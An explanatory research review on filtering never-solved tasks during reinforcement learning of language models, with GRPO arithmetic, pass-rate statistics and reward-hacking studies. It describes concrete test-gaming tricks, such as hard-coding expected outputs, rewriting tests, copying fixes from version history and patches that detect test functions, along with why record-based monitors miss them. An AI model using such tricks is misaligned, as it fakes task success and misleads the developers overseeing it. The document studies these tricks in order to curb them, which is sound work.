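# Dropping tasks a model never solves: effects on reward hacking and on learning

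## Pass rates, group-based training and the proposal to drop unsolved tasks

In reinforcement learning, a stage of language model training, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader is usually a program that compares a final number with the known answer or runs the submitted code against a set of tests. This grading takes so little compute that it can be repeated millions of times, but it rewards any answer the program accepts. Earning the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking, or test gaming when the grader is a set of unit tests.

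Any large collection of training tasks contains some that the model never solves, and developers often drop them. They first did this to save computing time and keep training stable. A newer reason is to avoid teaching the model to cheat. If the model can't solve a task honestly, it can earn reward only by fooling the grader, so cheating is all the task can teach. Other researchers object that a model has the most to learn from the hardest tasks.

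### From prompt to reward

HumanEval is a simple example of this arrangement. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 164 short Python problems for testing models. One problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, which is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list of whole numbers, counting positions from zero. It also gives three examples, including the list 5, 8, 7, 1, which should give 12 because 5 and 7 are at positions 0 and 2. The model writes the body of the function. A second program runs that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the host machine, and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Each comparison is a unit test, and a HumanEval problem has 7.7 of them on average. In training, the reward is typically 1 if every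 test passes and 0 otherwise.

An attempt is one complete answer to a task (many papers say "rollout"). Attempts at the same task differ because the model draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. A 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, passed the odd-number problem with probability 0.17 per attempt. The probability was 0.9 on an easier problem, adding one to every number in a list, and 0.005 on a harder one, writing a function that undoes a scrambling of characters. Current training tasks are much bigger. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes training a 501-billion-parameter model, the median attempt took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% ran for more than an hour.

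The measured pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader accepts. The honest pass rate is the share that solve the task, as judged by a grader the model cannot game. If the tests for the odd-number problem covered only the three examples in the prompt, a function that recognizes those three lists and returns 12, 9 and 0 would pass every time. The measured rate would be 100% and the honest rate zero. *SimHack* (2026) deliberately builds flaws like this into its experiments. In one environment, an attempt earns full reward if it passes either a thorough test suite or just the examples in the problem statement. In another, the model can write the testing function itself. Each attempt is labeled as a hack, correct or other, so the two rates can be calculated separately.

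A measured pass rate can also be lower than the honest one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks taken from GitHub, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* In one task, the tests required a second feature that the description never mentioned. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what the description asked and earned nothing, and the only rewarded attempt went beyond the description. The measured pass rate was therefore 2.5%, while the honest one was at least 75%. They also found that, on tasks that survived the audit, 26% of the distinct code changes that passed were wrong. Many of those are presumably ordinary bugs rather than tricks, but they earn the same reward.

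A further quantity, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating *n* attempts per task, counting the *c* correct ones, and averaging over tasks the expression

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* include no correct one. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Calling a problem "unsolved" therefore means little without stating how many attempts the model had. For each of the three problems above, the chance of seeing no success is as follows.

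| Problem | Chance of success per attempt | No success in 4 | No success in 8 | No success in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number | 0.9 | 0.01% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Sum odd numbers at even positions | 0.17 | 47% | 23% | under 0.001% |
| Undo the scrambling | 0.005 | 98% | 96% | 73% |

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Much of the work on this question trains with GRPO, group relative policy optimization, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task the model generates a group of *G* attempts (64 in *DeepSeekMath*; eight or 16 in many later projects). The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

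$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward of attempt *i*, and *A*<sub>i</sub> is its advantage. A positive advantage makes the whole attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared distance from the group mean. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share *p* of attempts pass, this equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

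If one of eight attempts at the odd-number problem passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failing attempt gets −0.38. If four passed, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a lone success gets a much stronger push than a common one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, lists this among the biases that come from dividing by the standard deviation. The formula does not take into account how an attempt passed.

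If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and so is the numerator for every attempt. The denominator is also 0, which is why implementations add a small constant to it. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) includes that constant in its formula. Each advantage is then 0, and because the update weights each attempt by its advantage, the group produces no update. The same happens when all eight pass. Both cases are called zero-variance groups. At a success chance of 0.005, 96% of groups of eight are all failures, and at 0.9 about 43% are all successes.

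One small exception is the penalty in the original GRPO objective for drifting away from a fixed reference copy of the model. This penalty does not depend on reward, so it can still change the model slightly after an all-fail group. Some later recipes leave the penalty out, and in those an all-fail group contributes nothing.

### Four reasons for a zero

A model may fail every attempt at a task because the task is too hard for it for now. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition-mathematics problems, and it never solved 147 of them. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 136 of those 147, so their difficulty depended on the model attempting them. Kong, Guo and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that difficulty also changes with training,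 since a problem that a model can't solve early on may be trivial to it later.

A task may also be unsolvable because its tests require something that can't be inferred from the description. Zhang and colleagues looked at the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model failed in all eight attempts, and found that 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to one task's description raised the model's pass rate from zero to seven in eight. Many such tasks are only nearly unsolvable, since an attempt can match the required wording or interface by luck.

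A broken environment produces zeros even when the task description and tests agree. A file that the tests need may be missing from the sandbox, a library may have removed a module that the code imports, or the memory limit may be too tight for any working solution. Developers screen for this by running a known solution first. Reflection AI required the reference solution to earn full reward in all five runs and a script that does nothing to earn none, but judged this check insufficient because a reference solution may not touch the parts of the environment that a model would use. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, likewise requires each task to be solvable, so that a failure reflects difficulty and not a fault in the environment.

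Finally, the model may have had too few attempts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 218 mathematics problems that an earlier selection rule had set aside because they had yielded no reward in training. The model solved 116 of these problems at least once when given 128 new attempts at each.

Every attempt in a group can fail because the task is really difficult, its description is underspecified, its environment is broken or the grading is faulty. GRPO receives the same zero rewards in all four cases, so a person or another model has to inspect each task to tell them apart. Reflection AI used model-based judges to do this for groups without a single success.

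### Filtering before training and during it

The zero-pass filter removes zero-pass tasks, which are tasks that a stated model never solves honestly in a stated number of attempts. Most developers approximate this filter because they have the measured pass rate rather than a count of honest successes.

An offline filter runs before training. A model attempts every candidate task a fixed number of times, and the developer deletes the tasks it never solves, often along with those that are too easy. Reflection AI filtered its terminal tasks, in which a model works by typing system commands, by discarding any that a strong model failed to solve in *k* attempts, though it acknowledged that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible. *ProgAgent* (2026) required a pass rate above 0 and below 0.8 at each of several sizes, which removed 35 of 250 candidates. *LEGO-RL* (2026) used a stricter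 rule. Of the 21,681 tasks left after checks of the environments and graders, it kept only the 2,699 that were solved one to three times in four trials. A task with the 0.17 success rate of the odd-number problem would fail such a screen 47% of the time, although it is well suited to training. The deleted tasks are not restored unless somebody tests them again with a better model.

An online filter works inside the training loop. The method comes from dynamic sampling in *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. At each step, the system generates 16 attempts for every prompt in a batch, discards the prompts on which all 16 were right or all were wrong, and draws new prompts until the batch of 512 is full. A discarded prompt can come up again later, so one that yielded only failures may then produce a success.

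*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling to make training more efficient and stable. Its argument begins with problems that the model always gets right. These become more common as training goes on, so fewer prompts in each batch carry any signal and the updates become noisier. Prompts that the model always fails are dropped for the same reason, and the argument does not involve cheating. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. In *DAPO*, the extra sampling appears to add little time, because a few very long answers dominate the generation time anyway, and the run reached a given score sooner with dynamic sampling. However, Kong and colleagues, training a 7-billion-parameter model, found dynamic sampling 2.33 times slower than their own method of choosing problems.

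The argument that these filters save compute does not show that either one reduces hacking. Suppose a task's tests contradict its description, seven attempts fail honestly, and the eighth finds a way round the tests. The rewards now differ, so an online filter keeps the group, and GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +2.65. If all eight had failed, the filter would have discarded the group, but that group would have been harmless. An offline filter similarly keeps the task if an attempt cheats successfully during screening. The worry is realistic, because in the early experiments behind *Maco-RL* (2026), models retrieved the finished fix from a project's version history and were rewarded for it. Measured pass rates are enough for saving compute, but a filter meant to prevent hacking needs pass rates that count only honest solutions. For this reason, Reflection AI also had a judge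 look for hacks among the successful attempts on its terminal tasks.

### Two views of the unsolved task

If a task's honest pass rate is zero, every rewarded attempt is a hack, so dropping the task removes only dishonest rewards. Reflection AI notes that impossible questions can lead to hacking, and Anthropic has written about training environments that cannot be solved without cheating. The argument for dropping such tasks holds only if the honest pass rate is really zero and stays zero throughout training. A training set without unsolved tasks would also still reward many wrong answers, because Zhang and colleagues found that at every level of difficulty, between 19% and 36% of passing changes were wrong.

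Zhu and Han, by contrast, consider problems just beyond a model's reach the most informative to train on, and cite a 2025 finding by Pikus and colleagues that the hardest problems bring the largest gains. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) contains a related criticism of dynamic sampling. When every prompt gets the same number of attempts, difficult prompts mostly yield no correct answers and are dropped. This shifts training toward problems of middling difficulty and may keep the model from improving where it still could.

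To keep groups from failing entirely, *Reinforce-Ada* gives hard problems more attempts, while Zhu and Han show the model part of a solution. Neither work disputes that a group in which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing. More attempts also make it more likely that the model finds a hack. If a model finds a loophole once in 200 attempts, a group of eight contains at least one hack about 4% of the time, and a group of 64 about 27% of the time. Whether the extra attempts help or harm depends on whether the model finds the honest solution or the loophole first.

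## Theory: what the filter changes in the training update

When a task has both an honest solution and a loophole, the model is more likely to be rewarded first for whichever it finds more often. If 0.1% of attempts hack the grader and 0.5% solve the task, the first rewarded attempt is a hack one time in six. If no attempt solves the task, the first rewarded attempt is always a hack. The zero-pass filter removes such tasks, and the arithmetic of GRPO gives a rough estimate of how much reinforcement for hacking disappears with them.

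### One hack among sixteen attempts

Suppose a group has 16 attempts, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and only one passes, by hacking. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the hack's advantage is 0.9375 divided by 0.242, or 3.87. Each of the 15 failures gets an advantage of −0.26. The hack's advantage is the largest that GRPO can give any attempt in a group of 16 with rewards of 0 or 1.

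Now suppose that eight of the other attempts solve the task honestly. Nine of the 16 pass, the mean is 0.5625, the standard deviation is 0.496, and every passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.88. The hack still gains, but by less than a quarter as much, and the honest attempts together carry eight times its weight. In general, if a share *p* of the group passes, each passing attempt gets

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

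Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for part of this difference. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the formulas for GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant that subtracts the group mean but omits the division. The table compares the two for groups that contain one hack.

| Passing attempts out of 16 | Hack's advantage, GRPO | Hack's advantage, Dr. GRPO | Combined honest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
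| 1 hack, no honest success | 3.87 | 0.94 | none |
| 1 hack, 1 honest success | 2.65 | 0.88 | equal to the hack's |
| 1 hack, 8 honest successes | 0.88 | 0.44 | 8 times the hack's |
| 1 hack, 15 honest successes | 0 | 0 | none, as all rewards are equal |

Losing the eight honest successes makes the hack's push 4.4 times as strong in GRPO, but only about twice as strong in Dr. GRPO. Under either formula, a zero-pass task has no honest successes to compete with the hack. Adding up the honest attempts' advantages assumes that these attempts push the model in roughly the same direction. Researchers have tested this competition between gradients in training runs that vary task difficulty.

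*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems to point the other way. It found GRPO the most consistently resistant to hacking of three algorithms, and attributes this to GRPO's normalization diluting extreme rewards. The size of the reward probably explains the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks advantages when the standard deviation is above 1 and enlarges them when it is below 1. The models in that study could earn an extreme reward by settling on a template. With rewards of 0 and 1, however, the standard deviation is never above 0.5, so the division at least doubles every advantage.

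### How often training finds a hack

A zero-pass task is harmless until an attempt hacks the grader, because a group of failures produces no update. If each attempt is a hack with probability *h*, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one is

$$1-(1-h)^{16}$$

At a hack rate of 0.1%, the chance that a group contains a hack is 1.6%. Over 1,200 visits to zero-pass tasks, for example three epochs over 400 tasks, GRPO would reinforce a hack in about 19 groups. The expected number is about two at a hack rate of 0.01% and 178 at 1%.

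The figure of 19 is probably too low, because it holds the hack rate at 0.1% while each of those updates tends to raise it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model this kind of growth with replicator dynamics, equations from evolutionary biology in which types with above-average fitness become more common. In their model of a single task with a perfect grader, a correct answer that starts at probability zero stays there, so learning never takes off. On a zero-pass task with a loophole that always works, the hack takes the place of the correct answer, since it is the only thing the grader rewards. Their equation for a perfect grader then becomes

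$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \eta\,[h(1-h)]^{3/2}$$

where η is the learning rate. Solving it shows that a hack rate climbing from 0.1% to 50% spends 69% of that time below 1%. A task can therefore look harmless for most of a run before hacking takes over. The equation assumes very large groups, and growth in groups of 16 would start even more slowly, because it implies an advantage of 31.6 for a hack at a rate of 0.1%, far above the limit of 3.87. On the other hand, a real language model might pick up the hack faster, because an update on one task also changes its behavior on similar ones.

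Rad and colleagues conclude that a faulty grader's mistakes slow learning without changing where it ends up, as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors. As predicted, accuracy rose when the grader met this condition and fell when it didn't. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that subtracting the group mean cancels the average reward for wrong answers. The remaining signal is proportional to Youden's index, which is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

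This result doesn't apply to zero-pass tasks. It assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, so training doesn't favor one wrong answer over another. But a hack passes reliably while other wrong answers fail. A zero-pass task also produces no correct answers to reward. If 1% of wrong answers are hacks that always pass and the rest fail, a grader that accepts every correct answer still has a Youden's index of 0.99, so it looks excellent until the hack becomes common.

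The starting hack rate depends heavily on how well hidden the loophole is. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted a file containing the answer to a Wordle game at six levels of concealment, from easily accessible to encrypted deep in a directory tree. It ran each of five models 30 times per level, and hack rates fell as the file became harder to find. Two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5, hacked every time at the easiest level and never at any other. But 30 clean runs do not rule out a hack rate that would matter in training, because a model that hacks 0.1% of the time would produce 30 clean runs 97% of the time.

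### Why online filtering misses the hacks

In the example of 1,200 visits, an online filter such as dynamic sampling discards the roughly 1,181 groups in which every attempt failed and keeps the 19 that contain a hack. If all 16 attempts later use the hack, the filter discards the task again, but by then the model has learned the hack.

Refilling the batch can increase the number of hacks. Suppose that 40% of groups have mixed rewards. To fill a batch with 512 such groups, the system must draw about 1,280 prompts, so it visits zero-pass tasks 2.5 times as often per update as without the filter. Groups with honest successes increase in the same proportion, so the balance between hacks and honest successes doesn't change. But the model gets more chances to discover a hack over a fixed number of updates.

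An offline filter that uses measured pass rates does better, because it can remove a task before any attempt has found the loophole. With 16 screening attempts per task and a hack rate of 0.1% per attempt, it removes 98% of the tasks the model never solves honestly. At a hack rate of 1% it removes 85%, and at 10% only 19%. The measured pass rate approximates the honest rate well only while the screening model rarely hacks. A stronger screening model may find more honest solutions, but it may also find more loopholes, and each loophole it finds keeps a task in the training set that the filter was supposed to remove.

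The filter therefore needs the honest pass rate, which cannot be determined from the grader's records. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume a training record that includes every prompt, attempt and grader verdict, along with the model's parameters and gradients. They compare a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are hacks. The grader and the training algorithm are the same in both, and neither uses the true correctness of an answer, so training produces the same distribution of records and a monitor that relies on those records alone cannot tell the two worlds apart.

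They also prove that no adjustment to training based only on this record can guarantee fewer hacks while preserving correct answers. For example, if one task has a single hack in 16 attempts and another has a single honest success in 16, their counts are identical. A rule strict enough to drop the first task therefore also drops the second, which the model has just begun to solve.

The proofs cover every possible way of labeling the accepted answers correct or incorrect, but developers usually know something about which labels are right. Someone who reads an attempt and sees that it deleted the tests can call it a hack. An accurate hidden test suite or judge model can also provide information about correctness that the grader did not. An online filter could use this information too, if it computed its pass rates after removing the hacks.

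### Hacking as a trait under selection

Evolutionary biology also offers a more general account of which behaviors spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that changes in a model's behavior during reinforcement learning follow the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Here a trait is any property that one can score for each attempt, such as 1 if it hacks the grader and 0 if it does not. Let *s* be that score, *T* its average over all attempts, and ω the probability of an attempt after an update divided by its probability before. Then

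$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The final term accounts for any change in an attempt's own score. Whether a given program hacks a given set of tests does not change during training, so this term is zero. That leaves the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait gain more probability than attempts without it.

In GRPO, the advantages within a group add up to zero, so a trait that all 16 attempts share gets no net reinforcement from the task, even if they all earn full reward. A task directly reinforces a trait only if some attempts show it, others do not, and those that show it tend to earn more. An unsolved task therefore has no effect before the first hack and a strong effect afterward.

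From the earlier figures, the covariance between advantage and hacking is 0.24 (3.87/16) in a group with one hack and no honest successes, and 0.055 (0.88/16) in a group with one hack and eight honest successes. One zero-pass group with a hack therefore adds as much to the push toward hacking as 4.4 groups with one hack and eight honest successes.

The filter also affects how strongly training discourages failed hacks. If half the attempts at a task succeed honestly, an attempt that tries a trick and fails gets an advantage of −1, so training discourages the trick. If every attempt fails, the failed trick gets an advantage of 0, and if one other attempt gets a hack past the grader, it gets only −0.26. A model can therefore try tricks on zero-pass tasks with little or no penalty. Removing those tasks means that more of the tricks it tries are on tasks where failure is penalized more heavily.

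Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a shortcut. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint suggesting one of the answers. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight attempts per question. Afterward they tested each trained model on separate questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right 25% of the time or less, wrong hints had almost no effect.

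With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it doesn't correlate with reward. The predicted change in hint-following came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. The experiment shows that the mix of training tasks can determine whether a shortcut spreads, including to questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It is only indirect evidence about the zero-pass filter, because Soubki and colleagues did not vary task difficulty and because a model that follows a correct hint does give the right answer. They also describe the equation as a way to account for changes between two versions of a model, which is different from forecasting a training run.

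*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a similar pressure in a setting where models could rewrite their own tests. The models hacked because they could not earn enough reward by solving tasks correctly, and rewriting the tests earned the same reward as a correct solution with less effort. This fits the covariance account, in which training reinforces a hack most when few honest attempts earn the same reward.

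### Loopholes and habits beyond the filter's reach

A filter that removes only tasks with an honest pass rate of zero will keep solvable tasks that have loopholes. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyze, if several kinds of answer are correct, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. A reliable hack gets the same reward as a correct answer, so the same reasoning should apply to hacks and correct answers. If a model starts out hacking a task 1% of the time and solving it 0.2% of the time, hacking should eventually crowd out solving. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes the same pattern as "rich-get-richer dynamics". A developer could set a higher cutoff and drop tasks with very low honest pass rates, but that would also remove hard tasks that have no loophole.

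Moya and colleagues give a condition for when hacks make up a growing share of accepted answers across the whole training set. Let *q* be that share, and let the vectors *s̄*<sub>H</sub>, *s̄*<sub>G</sub> and *s̄*<sub>N</sub> point in the directions that would make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely. Assuming that the grader accepts every correct answer, hacks gain ground exactly when the following sum is positive:

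$$q\,\lVert\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\rVert^2+(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N)$$

The term containing *q* is never negative and grows as hacks become more common. Dropping zero-pass tasks lowers *q*, but *q* stays above zero if loopholes remain in solvable tasks.

The other term, called correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when learning to give correct answers makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. For example, rewarding a model for searching a file system thoroughly could help it fix programs but help it even more to find stored answers. Dropping unsolved tasks does not directly address this, because the leakage can come from honest successes. When the term is negative and large enough, honest training reduces the hacked share.

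Loopholes in solvable tasks do not always make hacking grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training runs on three model families with ordinary but weak test suites. The share of reward going to wrong answers fell in one family and stayed flat in the other two, and it did not grow in a longer follow-up. In one run, nearly half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to code with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance. These were bugs that the tests missed, so the result is weaker evidence about deliberate tricks. But it suggests that developers could find many such tasks, including ones with healthy pass rates, by inspecting their tests.

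Hacking can also spread between tasks because a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, and *SimHack* found that it does. For example, a model that learns to edit tests on a solvable task might do the same on others. By preventing hacks on zero-pass tasks, the filter may therefore also reduce hacking on solvable ones. But it cannot stop a habit that starts on a solvable task, or remove one learned in earlier training.

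Other methods act on individual attempts, so they can also address hacks on solvable tasks. *From Rebound to Remedy* proposes scoring each attempt by how strongly the model's internal activity matches a "shortcut" pattern, and lowering the advantage of attempts that score above average. Moya and colleagues check some accepted answers for correctness and use the results to correct the update. In their experiment with a language model, reward was rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend.

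## Measurement studies: can a zero pass rate be trusted?

A zero-pass filter drops a task when the model fails every attempt, such as all 16, and it can make two kinds of error. It may discard a useful task because the model happened to fail every attempt at something it can solve, or keep a task it should drop because the model passed by hacking. Allowing more attempts makes it less likely that the filter discards a solvable task, but more likely that it keeps one the model only hacked.

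### What a run of failures rules out

If a model solves a task with probability *p* per attempt, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same bound for medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The table applies this bound to screening and also gives the chance that a task the model solves 2% of the time shows no successes.

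| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Chance that a 2% task shows no success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 85% |
| 16 | 17% | 72% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 27% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 8% |
| 512 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

Sixteen failures are therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a task. Codex solved the odd-number problem from HumanEval 17% of the time, yet it would still fail 16 times in a row in about one of every 20 screenings. The 147 competition problems that Zhu and Han's small model failed 64 times could each have a success rate of up to 4.6%.

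The share of dropped tasks that are solvable depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a collection contains 100 impossible tasks and 100 that the model solves 2% of the time. If tasks are dropped when the model fails all 16 attempts, all the impossible ones go, along with about 72 of the others, so 42% of the dropped tasks are solvable. With 64 attempts per task, that share falls to 21%.

Few projects screen much more deeply than that. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used 512 attempts per problem to find competition problems that a small model always failed or always solved. A problem that the model failed 512 times could still have a success rate of 0.6%. At that rate, three groups of 16 attempts during later training would include at least one success about a quarter of the time. The screen would also use more than ten times as many attempts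 per task as that training.

The formula assumes that screening and training happen under the same conditions. When Chakma and colleagues tested one 1.5-billion-parameter model with a tight limit on answer length, their grader could not find a final answer in 79% of the model's attempts. Two-thirds of the problems looked hard, mostly because of the length limit, and the researchers excluded that model from their evidence.

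### Unlearnable, or unmeasured

Chakma and colleagues re-examined a claim about hard problems from *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. In that paper, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models with GRPO on mathematics and called a problem hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time. They called a hard problem "unlearnable" if it earned at least one reward during training but the final model still solved it in under 10% of 32 attempts. They put problems that never earned a reward in a separate group, which made up between 24% and 47% of the hard problems, depending on the model. That range is on the high side because they included any problem that went unrewarded in any one of three training runs.

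Chen, He and Zhao found that unlearnable problems stayed unlearnable even when every group included a correct answer. They also found that the updates from these problems had little in common with updates from other problems. They concluded that the model represents such problems badly and that reinforcement learning can do little to fix this.

Chakma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a half-billion-parameter model, 1,023 problems from the MATH collection, groups of eight attempts and five training runs. They also gave one fixed version of the model 128 attempts at every problem, and 292 problems had a pass rate of 10% or less. The set sizes they report show how many of those 292 problems a developer would class as never solved under different rules.

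| Evidence for "never solved" | Problems out of 292 |
|---|---|
| No reward in at least one of the five runs | 218 |
| No reward in one particular run | 142 to 147 |
| No success in 128 attempts by the fixed model | 111 |
| No reward in any of the five runs | 64 |

In a typical run, the model never earned a reward on about half of the hard problems, but models in other runs earned one on most of those. On nine problems, the model earned a reward in all five runs, yet the fixed model failed all 128 attempts at each. The models differ from run to run, so chance doesn't explain all of these differences.

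Chakma and colleagues tested the same model twice, with 32 attempts per problem, to measure how much the list of hard problems changes by chance. They defined agreement as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Agreement was 0.80 for the same model tested twice and 0.75 for models from different runs, so about four-fifths of the disagreement between runs appears even when the model does not change.

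They then calculated how agreement should grow with the number of attempts. Let *q*<sub>n</sub>(*p*) be the chance that a problem with true success rate *p* gets the label "hard" after *n* attempts, and let *F* be the distribution of true success rates across problems. The expected agreement between two independent screenings is

$$J_n = \frac{\int q_n(p)^2 \, dF(p)}{\int \left[\,2q_n(p) - q_n(p)^2\,\right] dF(p)}$$

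The numerator is the share of problems that both screenings label hard, and the denominator is the share that at least one does. With *F* estimated from the 128-attempt data, the agreement is 0.63 for eight attempts, 0.73 for 16 and 0.88 for 128. Reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem, and 0.95 would take 2,111. As a test, the researchers predicted agreements of 0.81 for 40 attempts and 0.84 for 64 before collecting the data. The measured values were slightly higher, at 0.85 and 0.87.

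With eight attempts, a 10% cutoff drops the same problems as a zero-pass filter, because even one success is a 12.5% pass rate. The figure for eight attempts therefore applies directly to the zero-pass filter. Two screenings of the same model would agree on only 63% of the problems that either one dropped. With more attempts the two rules differ, and a zero-pass filter drops a task with pass rate *p* with probability *q*<sub>n</sub>(*p*) = (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Two 16-attempt zero-pass screenings would disagree 40% of the time about a task the model solves 2% of the time.

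The model did improve on the problems labeled unlearnable. Its reward on them rose by 4 percentage points per 100 training steps, compared with 11 for learnable problems and 38 for easy ones. It also had fewer chances to learn from them. An unlearnable problem produced a group with mixed results in an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for a learnable problem and 5.26 for an easy one.

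That shortage doesn't fully explain the slow progress, because 35 of 156 unlearnable problems contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't explain it either, because it made the updates from unlearnable problems larger, by about 17% compared with easy problems. The evidence from comparing updates also weakened. Updates from easy problems originally looked 2.3 times as similar to one another as updates from unlearnable problems, but the ratio fell to 1.5 when the comparison used the same number of correct answers for every problem. Only 28 of 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct answers to include in that comparison.

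Chakma and colleagues conclude that slow learning on these problems is real, that its cause is unknown, and that a few attempts are not enough to reliably label an individual problem unlearnable. Their unlearnable group excludes, by definition, problems that never earned a reward, so the 2.14 steps apply to tasks with rare successes. These are the tasks that a zero-pass screen based on few attempts is most likely to drop by mistake.

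It is less clear whether such mistakes hurt the final model. In a further experiment, one definition of the hard set removed 5% of the usable training signal and another removed 28%, but the resulting models differed by less than one point of accuracy on new problems. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size. All these results also come from one small model and one mathematics collection, with a shorter answer limit than in the original study. Raising the limit during testing changed the list of hard problems no more than repeating the test did, but Chakma and colleagues did not retrain with the longer limit.

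### When a wrong answer passes

Weak tests cause the opposite error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used short Python tasks with about three original tests each and rechecked the answers with about 100 extra tests per task. In 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one answer passed the original tests, every answer that passed them failed the extra tests. In those groups, GRPO reinforced only answers that the extra tests rejected.

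Some of these tasks would have been zero-pass tasks under a stricter grader. The untrained model never passed the extra tests on 17 of the 20 evaluation tasks with the leakiest original tests. A filter based on the original tests would have kept all 17, since each had at least one answer that passed them.

An online filter would do little better. On training tasks where every passing answer in the screen had failed the extra tests, 77% of groups had mixed rewards, so dynamic sampling would keep them. Only 15% of those mixed groups contained an answer that passed the extra tests, compared with 99% of mixed groups on tasks with no detected leak. These figures probably overstate the problem, because only about half of the rewarded answers that failed the extra tests had confirmed bugs, and some of the extra tests were faulty.

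Checking tasks for loopholes before training is limited by the same shortage of data as checking them for successes. Three tasks in the study had no detected leak in the screen, where they produced one, one and four passing answers, yet more than half of their rewards in training went to answers that failed the extra tests. If four passing answers are inspected and none is wrong, the true share of wrong answers among those that pass could still be as high as 60%, and hard tasks rarely produce many more passing answers than that.

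Larger software tasks have loopholes too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the tests and part of the correct fix for each task, and told it to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. He then ran every passing patch and the correct fix on additional inputs, and counted a task as hackable if their results differed.

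By this measure, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. One patch checked whether particular test functions were running and changed its behavior only for them. Another returned the exact text that the test expected, whatever the input. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, counted 14 tasks as hackable (28.6%), but on three of them the only passing "exploits" were the correct fix. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, between two and four of 16 usable tasks were hackable.

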